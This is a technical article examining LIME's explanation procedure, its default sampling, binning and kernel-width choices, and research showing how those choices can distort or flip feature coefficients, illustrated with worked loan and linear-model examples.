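# LIME's arbitrary sampling and kernel choices, and the methods meant to replace them

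## How LIME explains a single prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a machine-learning model's predictions one at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers citing the original as of January 2025. LIME makes altered copies of an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original input. LIME's software sets by convention how to alter the input and how fast the weight falls with distance from the original, and other choices can produce a different explanation of the same prediction. Much research now tries to replace these conventions with better-grounded choices. One example is MAPLE, which learns from a random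 forest (a collection of decision trees) which data points should count as neighbours.

### Why anyone wants one prediction explained

A black-box model is one that people use only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. Sometimes the owner keeps its internals secret. Often they are open, but as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, someone can read a neural network's code, check every coefficient, and still not understand how it arrived at a prediction. Below, f is the black-box model and x is the instance, the single input whose prediction needs explaining.

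Ribeiro and colleagues start with the example of a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has the flu. With just the prediction, the doctor can only accept or reject it. An explanation would list sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor could then compare this list with what they know about flu.

Accuracy on held-out data does not show whether a classifier relies on sensible features. In one experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% right on posts it had not seen. LIME's explanations of its predictions highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The same classifier was only 57.3% accurate on web pages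 about the two subjects.

### The procedure

LIME goes through six steps for each instance.

1. It translates the instance into interpretable features, which are simplified on/off inputs that a person can read. For text, each feature is "this word is present". For images, each is "this superpixel is visible", a superpixel being a connected patch of similar pixels. For tables, the software cuts every numerical column into bins, and the feature is "this value lies in the same bin as the instance's value". The black-box model may work on something quite different, such as word embeddings (long lists of numbers that stand for words).
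2. It makes perturbed points by switching some of these features off at random. In the 2016 version LIME first draws how many features to keep and then which ones. From "I hate this movie" it might make "I hate movie" or "I this movie".
3. It gives each perturbed point to the black-box model and records the output. For a classifier this is the probability of one class, and each class gets its own explanation.
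4. It gives each perturbed point a weight that falls with the point's distance from the instance.
5. It selects at most K features. Ribeiro and colleagues use Lasso, a form of regression with a penalty that holds most coefficients at exactly zero. Loosening the penalty bit by bit lets features in, until there are K of them.
6. It fits a weighted linear model on those K features by least squares. The coefficients are the explanation.

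The model from the last step is the local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the black-box model near one instance but not necessarily elsewhere. Step 3 takes almost all of the computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining one prediction takes under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 perturbed points, and about ten minutes for an image network.

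### The objective and the kernel

Behind the recipe stands a minimisation problem:

explanation(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here G is the family of models simple enough to show to a person, and g is one candidate from it. L measures how badly g imitates f around x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. The symbol πₓ is the proximity kernel, the function that turns distance from x into a weight. For linear surrogates L is a weighted squared loss:

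L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all perturbed points. Each point has two forms. The black-box model takes z as input, such as a sentence with words missing, while z′ is a row of ones and zeros recording which interpretable features are on. The bracket is the surrogate's error at that point, and the kernel weights that error. The complexity term Ω is zero for a surrogate with at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise, which limits the surrogate to K features. Solving this exactly would take too much computation, so Ribeiro and colleagues select the features first and then fit the surrogate.

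The kernel itself is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance between the instance and the perturbed point and σ is the kernel width. A point at distance zero has weight 1, and a point at distance σ has weight 0.37. The software has a slightly different formula. In *lime tabular*, a copy of the package's code for tables, the kernel is the square root of exp(−D²/w²), which equals exp(−D²/2w²), so a point at distance w still has weight 0.61. A width of 1 in the code corresponds to a σ of about 1.41 in the paper.

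The minimisation has a solution for every value of σ, but each value defines a different error to minimise, so one cannot choose σ by trying several widths and keeping the one with the smallest loss. The same is true of the method for drawing the perturbed points. The minimisation determines neither choice, and together they define the neighbourhood, the set of weighted points to which LIME fits the surrogate.

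### A worked example with three columns

Take an invented lender whose model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. The table has three columns: income, existing debt and age. LIME cuts each at its quartiles, so that a quarter of past applicants fall into each bin. Unknown to the user, the model starts at 0.50 and adds an amount for each column:

- for income, from the lowest quarter to the highest: −0.20, −0.10, 0, +0.20;
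- for debt, from the lowest quarter to the highest: +0.10, +0.05, 0, −0.15;
- for age, nothing.

The applicant is 34, in the second quarter for age, and has an income of 62,000 and a debt of 18,000, both in the top quarter. The model's output is 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.55.

With three columns the default kernel width is 0.75 × √3, or about 1.30. (Garreau and von Luxburg write the default as √(0.75d) for d columns, which would make it 1.5, but the package's code and documentation both have 0.75 × √d.) The squared distance is the number of columns in which a perturbed point has left the applicant's bin. Here are the applicant and three perturbed points of the kind LIME might draw:

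| Income, debt, age | Same bin? | Black-box output | Weight | Surrogate output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62,000, 18,000, 34 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 71,000, 4,000, 38 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 30,000, 15,000, 61 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 19,000, 1,000, 47 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

With enough points, the fit converges to an intercept of 0.45 and coefficients of +0.30 for "income in the top quarter", −0.20 for "debt in the top quarter" and 0 for the age bin. The income coefficient is the difference between the effect of being in the top quarter, +0.20, and the average effect of being in the other three, −0.10.

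So +0.30 compares this applicant's income bin with the average of the other three. It is not a slope, so it can't be used to predict the effect of another 1,000 of income. In the last row of the table, the surrogate is off by 0.05 because the model distinguishes the lowest income quarter from the second-lowest, while the surrogate only distinguishes the top quarter from the rest. The example is also an easy case, because the model only adds up its columns. For such a model, every kernel width gives the same coefficients, apart from sampling noise and a slight effect of the penalty in the default fit. When columns interact, the coefficients depend on the kernel width.

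Garreau and von Luxburg prove two of these properties in general, for large samples and without the feature-selection step. Columns that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, and for a linear model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own. These results are reassuring about simple models, but Garreau and von Luxburg also find artefacts that can mislead for models built from rectangular regions, such as decision trees.

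For text, a coefficient instead represents the effect of deleting a word. In an example from *LIME* (2016), the blog post that accompanied the method, the probability of "atheism" is 0.57 and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the post reports a result close to that. For linear text models, Mardaoui and Garreau show in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) that LIME's coefficient for a word is roughly the model's coefficient for that word times the word's TF-IDF value, a count that is scaled down for words common to many documents.

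### The defaults and where they come from

The LIME documentation lists the package's default values. The last column gives the support Ribeiro and colleagues offer for each.

| Setting | Tables | Images | Text | Support in the 2016 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable features | Quartile bins | Superpixels | Words | Argued for words and superpixels; nothing on bins |
| Perturbed points | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | None |
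| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine | Cosine | Cosine for text and Euclidean for images, as examples only |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √columns | 0.25 | 25 | None |
| Most features in an explanation | 10 | 100,000, in effect all | 10 | A short list is argued for, the number is not |
| Surrogate | Ridge regression | Ridge regression | Ridge regression | Linear form argued for; least squares, not ridge |

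The paper covers only text and images. The version for tables came with the software, so the paper provides no support for its quartile bins or its rule for setting the kernel width. The paper does use 5,000 perturbed points, but in a timing test on a laptop. For the experiments with simulated users, Ribeiro and colleagues drew 15,000 points and set the other parameters by cross-validation, which tests values on held-out data. For images, the package uses cosine distance by default, whereas the paper names Euclidean distance.

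Ridge regression matters least. It is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and TensorWatch's copy of the package's fitting function, *explain_instance_with_data()*, sets the penalty to 1. Garreau and von Luxburg found the result indistinguishable from ordinary least squares at 5,000 points, unless the kernel is so narrow that most weights are close to zero. The feature selection method depends on how many features the user requests. For up to six, the package adds them one at a time. For more than six, it fits one model to all the features and keeps those with the largest weights.

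### Fidelity and stability

An explanation of this kind needs both fidelity and stability to be useful. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black-box model's near the instance. Stability is how little the explanation changes when someone runs the method again or moves the instance slightly. A program that printed the same list for every applicant would be perfectly stable, but its explanations would be worthless.

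The original evidence for LIME's fidelity is good but limited. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any product review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. The test used text, the larger sample and the tuned settings. It also measured whether LIME identifies the right features, which is a less demanding test than whether it matches the model's outputs. With each explanation, the package gives a fidelity score, R², which is the share of variation in the black-box outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The package computes R² on the same perturbed points, with the same weights, that it used to fit the surrogate. A high score therefore shows that the surrogate fits the neighbourhood LIME chose, but not whether that neighbourhood was a sensible choice.

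The 2016 paper addresses stability in one sentence, where Ribeiro and colleagues write that the method is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the kernel weights the samples. They report no measurement to support this. Weighting does not obviously improve stability, since it reduces the influence of distant points but leaves fewer points to determine the fit. Knab and colleagues now list instability among LIME's five main problems and cite several studies on it. They add that a user who sees an explanation change cannot tell whether the explainer or the model caused the change. Two runs on the same instance can differ only because of the explainer, but when the instance has changed, the model may also behave differently there.

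### What a user decides by accepting the defaults

Explaining a table row with LIME's default settings means accepting several assumptions that the resulting bar chart doesn't show. The defaults assume that quartiles are the right bins for every column, and that leaving the bin in one column moves a point as far away as leaving it in any other. They also assume that 5,000 points and ten features are enough, and that a linear fit is adequate at the scale set by the kernel width.

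The width is the hardest of these to defend. Christoph Molnar, in his textbook chapter *LIME*, asks "where does the 0.75 even come from?" and can only suggest trying several widths and seeing whether the explanations make sense. Other software uses different values. DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, a wrapper around the same explainer for tables, sets the width to 25 regardless of the number of columns. In the loan example, that would raise the weight of a perturbed point sharing no bin with the applicant from 0.41 to 0.998, so near and distant points would count almost equally. Interpreto, a library for explaining language models, draws 100 perturbed points by default, while the original package draws 5,000 for text. The documentation of ELI5, which has its own implementation of LIME, warns that a neighbourhood of a different size can produce the opposite explanation.

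## How LIME draws its perturbed points

The kernel can only weight points that LIME has already drawn. If very few of them lie near the instance, a narrow kernel leaves the surrogate with almost nothing to fit, and a wide kernel makes the surrogate fit mostly distant points. LIME samples tables, images and text differently, and the resulting points lie at very different distances from the instance.

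### Tables

LIME's default tabular code differs from its documentation, which describes the method as "randomly perturbing features from the instance". The steps below follow *lime tabular* and, for the binning, uithub's plain-text copy of the official repository.

1. When the user sets up the explainer, it cuts each numerical column at the quartiles of the training data. For each bin it stores the share of training rows inside, their mean and their standard deviation.
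2. For each perturbed point, and for each column separately, it picks a bin at random. The probability of a bin is its share of the training rows, which is about a quarter unless many rows have the same value.
3. It records whether that bin matches the instance's.
4. For the black-box model's input, it draws a number inside the picked bin from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with the bin's own mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges. The outermost bins end at the smallest and largest training values.

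The first of the 5,000 points is the instance itself, and the package draws the other 4,999 at random. For a categorical column, such as occupation, it draws a category according to its frequency in the training data and sets the feature to 1 if the category matches the instance's.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 don't use the instance, so LIME draws from the same distribution for every applicant in the loan example instead of making small changes to each applicant's own income. The applicant only determines which draws count as matches, which in turn determines the weights.

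A perturbed value can also differ from the original and still count as a match. If the top quarter of incomes starts at 58,000 and the highest income among past applicants is 900,000, any income in that range counts as a match for 62,000.

The truncation keeps most values within the range of the training data, but they can still be odd. A column that counts children will produce values such as 1.4 unless the user declares it categorical. In the uithub copy, the code also wrongly returns 0 in place of a column's lowest value when more than a quarter of the rows share that value, because the first bin then has no width. A rating from 1 to 5 could therefore reach the model as 0.

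### Tables without bins

If a user turns binning off, LIME draws each numerical column from a normal distribution with that column's standard deviation in the training data. The surrogate is then fitted to the rescaled values, so each coefficient gives the change in the surrogate's prediction per standard deviation. The package never bins data stored as a sparse matrix, a format for tables made up mostly of zeros, and it changes only the instance's non-zero entries.

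These normal distributions are centred on each column's mean, not on the instance. For an instance two standard deviations above the mean in some column, only 2.3% of the draws lie above it and about 6% lie within half a standard deviation of it. The option *sample_around_instance* centres the distributions on the instance, which raises these shares to 50% and 38%, but the points are still spread as widely as the training data. Even with this option, if there are ten columns, an average of only 0.3 out of 5,000 points will lie within half a standard deviation of the instance in every column.

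The *sample_around_instance* option does nothing when binning is on, because the only code in *lime tabular* that uses it is in the branch for unbinned data. That copy of the code is older than the current documentation, which adds another way of spreading the draws but has no warning that the option requires binning to be off. The documentation does include a note that the choice of binning method "only matters if discretize_continuous is True". Binning is on by default, so someone who changes only *sample_around_instance* will get the same scattered points as before, probably believing that they are now local.

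### Images and text

For an image, the package tosses a fair coin for each superpixel and hides those that come up 0, so half of them disappear on average. It then has to put something in their place. Ribeiro and colleagues describe hidden superpixels as greyed out, but the code on uithub fills each one with its own average colour, unless the user sets a single colour for all of them. (The code's own comment on this setting is wrong: it promises the average colour of the whole image.)

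This replacement value matters because a coefficient measures the effect of swapping the patch for its replacement. A patch of clear blue sky barely changes when LIME fills it with the patch's average colour, so its coefficient will be close to zero even if the classifier depends heavily on the sky. Filling the patch with black would reveal that dependence, but it would also add a hard-edged black shape that the classifier might respond to. Neither colour amounts to "no information", and the package has no rule for choosing between them.

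For text, the package still draws the number of distinct words to remove first, as in the 2016 version, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. By default, it deletes every occurrence of each chosen word but keeps the spaces and punctuation, so when it removes all the words, only spaces and punctuation remain. If the user specifies that word order matters, the package treats each position separately and replaces removed words with the string "UNKWORDZ". A classifier with a fixed word list will skip that string, but a neural model that breaks unknown words into fragments will process it as nonsense text, so here too the result can depend on the filler.

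### How far away the points lie

The probabilities follow from the schemes above, assuming that the instance has ten interpretable features in each case and that the table's bins are equally likely.

| | Chance that one feature stays on | Average number on | Points with eight or more on, per 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 1/4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Images | 1/2 | 5 | 273 |
| Text | 45% on average | 4.5 | 1,000 |

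A fifth of the text points differ from the instance in only one or two words, while the typical tabular point falls outside the instance's bin in seven or eight of the ten columns. About 78% of the tabular points match the instance's bin in three columns or fewer, and roughly 280 of the 5,000 match it in none. Only about one run in 210 would contain a point that matches in all ten.

More columns make this worse. With 20 columns, a run of 5,000 points has about a 1 in 500 chance of including one that shares at least 16 of its 20 bins with the instance. Drawing more points hardly helps, because the share of close points shrinks exponentially as columns are added. LIME's description of its samples as a cloud around the instance is reasonable for a table with two or three columns. In the three-column loan example, about 780 of the 5,000 points match the applicant in at least two columns. For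 a table of ordinary width, the surrogate is fitted mostly to the model's behavior away from the instance.

### What the bins do to an explanation

Garreau and von Luxburg show that two instances with the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. This happens because LIME uses almost nothing about the instance except its bins. An explanation is therefore constant inside a bin and can change abruptly at its edge.

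That makes a common stability check misleading. Because LIME cannot detect a rise in the applicant's income from 62,000 to 63,000, its explanation will stay the same apart from noise, even if the model's output drops sharply between the two values.

Garreau and von Luxburg also found that going from four bins to five can send the coefficients of a linear model nearly to zero. The reason is that a coefficient compares the instance's bin with the others, as in the loan example. For a linear model with equally likely bins, this comes to

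coefficient = slope × (average value in the instance's bin − average value in the other bins)

If the instance falls in a bin whose average equals that of the rest of the column, the bracketed term is zero and so is the coefficient, no matter how steep the slope is. This can happen in the middle bin when the number of bins is odd.

A hypothetical column shows the size of the effect. Its values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the model's output rises by 1 for each unit increase in the column, and the instance's value is 55.

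| Number of bins | Instance's bin | Average inside | Average of the others | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 to 75 | 62.5 | 45.8 | +16.7 |
| 5 | 40 to 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 to 66.7 | 58.3 | 48.3 | +10 |
| 10 | 50 to 60 | 55 | 49.4 | +5.6 |

The model and the instance are the same in every row, yet this feature could rank first in the explanation with four bins and would drop out of it with five. Crossing a bin edge changes the weight just as much. With four bins, LIME gives +16.7 to an instance at 51 and −16.7 to an instance at 49, although the model's outputs for them differ by only 2.

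As noted earlier, LIME's coefficients are proportional to those of a linear model, but the factor of proportionality differs from column to column, depends on where the instance lies, and can be zero or negative. The coefficients are still correct as comparisons between bins, but a reader who takes the sign to show whether raising a value raises the output will misread about half of them.

As the bins become narrower and more numerous, the coefficient in the example approaches +5, which has a clear meaning as the gap between 55 and the column's average of 50. But matches also become rarer. The package has an option to cut at the deciles instead of the quartiles. With ten columns and decile bins, an average point shares only one bin with the instance, and the number of points sharing at least five falls from about 390 to about 8 in 5,000.

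Another option in the package fits a small decision tree to each column and places the bin edges where the training labels change, making at most eight bins. This is better motivated than using quartiles, but the training labels can change at different places from the model's outputs. The option also handles one column at a time, so it can miss an edge that only matters in combination with another column. The package's guide for contributors, also in the uithub copy, lists finding better alternatives to binning as one of the remaining tasks.

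### Points unlike any training data

Because LIME draws each feature independently, it also produces combinations of values that never occur together. These perturbed points are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike anything in the data the model was trained on. In a table with columns for age and years in work, LIME will combine the lowest quarter for age with the highest quarter for years in work in one point out of 16, or about 310 of 5,000, although no 24-year-old has worked for 35 years. If a table has five separate pairs of columns, each with one impossible combination of quarters, about 28% of the points contain at least one impossible combination.

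Garreau and von Luxburg note that the sampling ignores correlations between features, and Christoph Molnar raises the same objection in his chapter on LIME. Critics object that the points break the dependencies in the data and query the model in regions where training never constrained its output. The model's outputs there may be accidents of how it extrapolates, and the surrogate fits those accidents as well as the model's learned behavior. Images and text have the same problem. For example, a classifier trained on whole photographs was probably never trained on one with half its patches flattened.

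The effect on an explanation can be large. Suppose a model uses only age and years in work. It outputs 0.50 for every combination found in real people, but 0.90 for the impossible combination of a low age and many years in work, since nothing in training ruled that out. The instance is a 24-year-old with two years in work, in the lowest quarter for both. With the default kernel width and many points, LIME gives the age bin a coefficient of about +0.09 and the years-in-work bin about −0.05, even though neither feature affects the output for real people.

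The defence is that LIME explains the model and not the data. The model has an output for every input, and the +0.09 correctly reflects how it behaves over the points LIME drew. If a typing error turns two years in work into 35, the lender's system will output 0.90. Someone checking the model before release would want to know this, and a method that used only realistic points would never find it.

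Breaking the dependencies between columns also helps show which columns the model uses. Suppose two columns always fall in matching bins and the model uses only one of them. If LIME drew only realistic rows, the two interpretable features would be identical, and no regression could determine which one the model uses. Ridge regression would assign half the effect to the unused column. Independent draws avoid this because they let the two features differ. Garreau and von Luxburg's guarantee that ignored columns get a coefficient of zero applies to independent draws, and it would not hold here if LIME sampled realistic rows.

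Which side is right depends on what the user wants to know. The defenders have a good case when the aim is to find faults in a model, since strange inputs do reach deployed systems. The critics have the better case when the aim is to tell the 24-year-old why the output was 0.50. LIME's surrogate is supposed to be faithful near the instance, but the kernel doesn't reduce a point's weight for being impossible. It counts mismatched bins, so a 24-year-old with 35 years in work gets the same weight as a 24-year-old with five, if both fall outside the instance's years-in-work bin. Querying such points can be useful, but that doesn't justify treating them as near neighbours of a real person.

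The contributors' guide suggests "some form of conditional sampling", which means drawing each feature's value based on the values of the others. For data other than text, ELI5's version of LIME already estimates the density of the data and samples from that estimate. Realistic sampling would also make explanations harder to manipulate. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model's builder can manipulate explanations from LIME and SHAP, another method that queries a model with altered inputs, by making the model behave differently on off-distribution points than on real data.

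## What the kernel width does to an explanation

In a table with a typical number of columns, most of LIME's perturbed points lie far from the instance, so only the kernel can make the surrogate local. The kernel width controls how much more heavily nearby points are weighted, and the default for tables gives them only slightly more weight. When columns interact in the model, changing the width can also change a coefficient's sign.

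### The two extremes

With a very wide kernel, every perturbed point has a weight close to 1. Garreau and von Luxburg derive the coefficients for tabular data in this limit. Each one is the model's average output over the points that match the instance's bin in that column, minus its average over the points that don't. In both averages the other columns take values from the whole table, so the coefficient describes the model's global behavior. Two applicants can still get different explanations, but only because their bins differ. With binning turned off, every instance gets the same linear fit, apart from sampling noise and feature selection.

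With a very narrow kernel, only the instance itself and any points that match it in every column keep a noticeable weight. All the interpretable features of these points equal 1. A regression can't estimate the effect of a feature that never changes, so at best it predicts a constant, with every coefficient at zero.

LIME's surrogate becomes uninformative as the region shrinks, even though a smaller region should be easier to approximate with a straight line. This happens because the software draws the points without regard to the kernel width.

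### How weakly the default localises a table

With m mismatched columns and a kernel width of w, the package gives a perturbed point the weight exp(−m/(2w²)). For a table with d columns, the default width of 0.75 × √d turns this into

weight = exp(−m / (1.125d))

A point's weight depends only on the share of columns that are mismatched, however many columns the table has. A point mismatched in half the columns has a weight of 0.64. The average point is mismatched in three quarters of them and has a weight of 0.51. A point mismatched in every column has a weight of 0.41, as in the three-column loan example. The closest possible point therefore counts only 2.4 times as much as the most distant one.

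There is another way to see how little this does. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, prove that weighting the points is equivalent to drawing them from a different distribution and giving them all the same weight. For a table with four equally likely bins per column, the equivalent distribution matches the instance's bin in each column with probability

q = 1 / (1 + 3 × exp(−1/(2w²)))

Without a kernel, q is 25%. With ten columns and the default kernel width, q is 26.7%, which raises the average number of matching columns from 2.5 to 2.67.

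A narrower kernel would raise it further but leave fewer usable points. The next table gives the figures for ten columns and 5,000 perturbed points.

| Kernel width | Weight of a point matching no bin | Average matching columns, with unlimited points | Combined weight of the 5,000 points | Share held by the instance itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.99 | 2.50 | 4,970 | 0.02% |
| 2.37 (default) | 0.41 | 2.67 | 2,590 | 0.04% |
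| 1 | 0.007 | 3.55 | 152 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.11 | 1.1 | 87% |
| 0.25 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.99 | 1.0 | over 99% |

At a width of 1, the average weighted point still differs from the instance in more than six of the ten columns. At 0.5 the points would be reasonably close, but the instance alone holds 87% of the weight. The combined weight at that width is only 1.1, so the default ridge penalty, which is negligible when the combined weight is 2,590, pushes the coefficients almost to zero. So in a ten-column table no width gives a fit that is both local and based on enough points.

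Turning binning off changes little at the default width. LIME then measures distance in standard deviations. With ten columns, the default kernel shifts the weighted centre of the perturbed points only 15% of the way from the mean to the instance and narrows their spread by 8%.

### A coefficient that changes sign

The earlier loan model only added up its columns, so the width had no effect on its coefficients. Suppose instead that income and debt interact:

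- if income is in the top quarter, the output is 0.70 with a debt in the top quarter and 0.60 with a smaller debt;
- if income is lower, the output is 0.30 with a debt in the top quarter and 0.40 with a smaller debt.

Age still has no effect, and the applicant is in the top quarter for both income and debt. A smaller debt would lower the output by 0.10 for this applicant but raise it by the same amount for most other people in the table.

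With many points, LIME's coefficient for the debt bin is a mixture of the two effects:

debt coefficient = q × 0.10 + (1 − q) × (−0.10)

Here q, the probability from the formula above, is the weighted share of points that match the applicant's income bin. The kernel width affects the coefficient only through q.

| Kernel width | q | Debt coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.25 | −0.050 |
| 1.30 (default for three columns) | 0.31 | −0.038 |
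| 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | +0.042 |
| 0.25 | 0.999 | +0.100 |

With the default width, the explanation lists the applicant's large debt as evidence against repayment, although in the model it counts in favour. A width of 0.5 gives the right sign, and with three columns there are enough points to use it. The sign changes at a width of 0.67 whether the table has three columns or ten, but with ten columns the 5,000 points have a combined weight of only about 6 at that width, so noise and the ridge penalty would distort the result.

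Kernel width sets the scale of a LIME explanation. The −0.038 comes from a wide kernel and can be defended as a description of most of the table, where large debts go with lower outputs. A narrow kernel describes what holds for applicants like this one. Both descriptions are true of the model, but LIME's bar chart shows neither the width nor the scale it implies, and users choose a local method to learn about one case. An applicant who reads the default explanation and pays off part of the debt would see the score fall.

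The last row of the table needs a qualification. Garreau and von Luxburg write that the coefficients go to zero as the width does, and the software does behave this way. At a width of 0.25, the ridge penalty would shrink the +0.100 to about +0.007. But their exact formula assumes no penalty and unlimited points, and under those assumptions the coefficient approaches +0.10, the true local effect. The same paper shows that for linear models the coefficients don't depend on the width, which would be impossible if they always went to zero. The zeros come from the penalty and the shortage of close points, so a method that drew its points closer to the instance could avoid them.

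### Images: the same width with a different distance

For images, the package combines a width of 0.25 with cosine distance, which depends only on the share of superpixels that remain visible:

D = 1 − √(share visible)

A typical perturbed image has half its superpixels hidden, which gives a distance D of 0.29 and a weight of 0.50. For an image with 20 superpixels, about 95% of the perturbed images have weights between 0.19 and 0.81. The image kernel is therefore more selective than the one for tables, but most perturbed images still influence the explanation.

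Tan and colleagues come to a very different conclusion. They write that at a width of 0.25, an image with half of its 20 superpixels hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and they trace LIME's instability to weights of this size. Their calculation uses Euclidean distance, for which the squared distance is the number of hidden superpixels. The two distances give very different weights at the same width:

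| Hidden superpixels, out of 20 | Cosine distance, package's kernel | Euclidean distance, Tan and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 0.87 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| 10 | 0.50 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 15 | 0.14 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ |

Their formula also lacks the factor of 2 in the package's kernel. Including it would change 10⁻⁷⁰ to 10⁻³⁵, which is just as negligible.

Tan and colleagues explain in an appendix that they used Euclidean distance because the 2016 LIME paper recommends it for images. But the kernel width of 0.25 comes from the LIME software, which pairs it with cosine distance. In their experiments on 100 ImageNet photographs, with 2,048 perturbed points each, LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, meaning that the surrogate was almost constant. This is good evidence of what a very narrow kernel does, but it doesn't show that LIME's default for images has the same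 problem, because the default uses cosine distance.

Other software also shows that a kernel width means little without the distance it is used with. The LIME documentation gives a width of 25 for text. Applied directly to cosine distance, this would put every weight above 0.999, but the code first multiplies the distance by 100, so the effective width is 0.25, the same as for images. DEEL's own implementation of LIME uses Euclidean distance with a default width of 45 for colour images. According to its documentation, users should adapt the width to the size of their inputs, since otherwise all the weights may fall close to zero and make the results poor or undefined. The R version defaults to Gower distance, which can combine numerical and categorical columns, as R-universe's *Package 'lime'* documents. The kernel width then has no effect, but users can adjust a power to which the package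 raises the distance.

### A linear model that loses a feature

A linear model is the easiest test for LIME because its slopes are known and the same everywhere. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, showed that even in this case, the choice of kernel width can remove an important feature from the explanation.

They analysed a modified version of LIME for tables. It samples each column from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, then divides the column into bins at its quartiles. Unlike the LIME package, it bases each point's weight on the distance between its actual values and the instance's, so a point just across a bin edge can weigh more than one at the far end of the instance's own bin. It uses no regularisation penalty or feature selection.

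In each column, the weighted points then follow a normal curve centred between the column's mean and the instance's value x:

centre = (w²μ + s²x) / (w² + s²)

A narrow kernel puts the centre close to the instance, and a wide one puts it close to the mean. For a column in which the model has slope a, the coefficient converges to

coefficient = −aθ / (α(1 − α))

where α is the share of the total weight that lies in the instance's bin. The term θ compares the height of the weighted curve at the two edges of the bin. It is the height at the upper edge minus the height at the lower edge, multiplied by the curve's variance. Some algebra gives the formula a simpler reading:

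coefficient = slope × (weighted average inside the bin − weighted average outside it)

This is the same comparison between bins that the package makes, except that here both averages change with the kernel width.

The paper's example is f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ in a table with ten columns. Over 20 runs with 10,000 points each, at a kernel width of 1, the coefficients were close to the theoretical values of 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and zero for the eight the model ignores. The model's two slopes are equal in size, yet the first feature appears almost three times as important. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the width to 0.53, the second feature's coefficient dropped to zero. The first feature's coefficient remained clearly non-zero, so the kernel was still wide enough to produce a fit.

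A feature vanishes when the centre of the weighted curve falls exactly on the midpoint of the instance's bin. The curve then has the same height at both edges, so θ is zero, and the averages inside and outside the bin are equal. Writing b for the midpoint, this happens when

w² = s² × (x − b) / (b − μ)

A width that satisfies this exists only if the right-hand side is positive, so the midpoint must lie between the column's mean and the instance's value. The two outermost bins have no midpoint in this analysis because they extend to infinity, so only features in the inner bins can vanish.

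Take a column with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a slope of +10, and an instance at 0.5. The instance's bin runs from 0 to 0.674, with its midpoint at 0.337. The formula gives a vanishing width of about 0.69, and the coefficients at other widths are:

| Kernel width | Coefficient for a slope of +10 |
|---|---|
| Very wide | +4.3 |
| 1 | +1.3 |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −1.9 |

The coefficient is zero at one kernel width and has the wrong sign at smaller widths. At those widths, someone who reads it as a slope would conclude that raising the feature's value lowers the output. Near the width where it is zero, the coefficient is so small that the feature would drop out of a short list of features.

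Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when LIME explains a linear model, the surrogate's error at the instance itself is generally not zero, however many points LIME draws. 100 repetitions of the experiment confirmed this. They add that their theorem does not provide a principled way to choose the kernel width.

### Why the package behaves differently on linear models

Garreau and von Luxburg later analyzed the package's default code and found that the width has no effect on the coefficients of a linear model. The difference arises because the package measures distance by counting only mismatched bins, so a value just outside the instance's bin gets the same weight as one at the far end of the column.

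For a single column, the kernel therefore multiplies all the non-matching points by one common factor. This makes them count less as a group, but doesn't change their average, nor the average of the points that match. A linear model's coefficient depends only on the difference between these two averages, so it is the same at every width. In the modified version, by contrast, narrowing the kernel favours the non-matching values closest to the instance, which shifts the average outside the bin. (The number of bins can still cancel a coefficient in the package, as described earlier.)

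Turning binning off doesn't make the feature vanish either. The package then uses distances between actual values, but the surrogate is linear in those same values, so it can reproduce a linear model exactly at any kernel width, apart from the effect of the penalty. The feature vanishes only when bins are combined with value-based distances, which the package doesn't offer as standard. The 2020 result is therefore a reason for caution when writing a new version of LIME, but it isn't direct evidence against the package.

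The package has no such protection for models with interactions. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regressor, a smooth non-linear model, on a wine dataset and explained one prediction at many kernel widths, with 100 runs of 1,000 points at each. One of the four coefficients they plotted passed through zero and changed sign as the width grew. They call this worrying because such a coefficient may be among the largest, which are the ones shown to the user.

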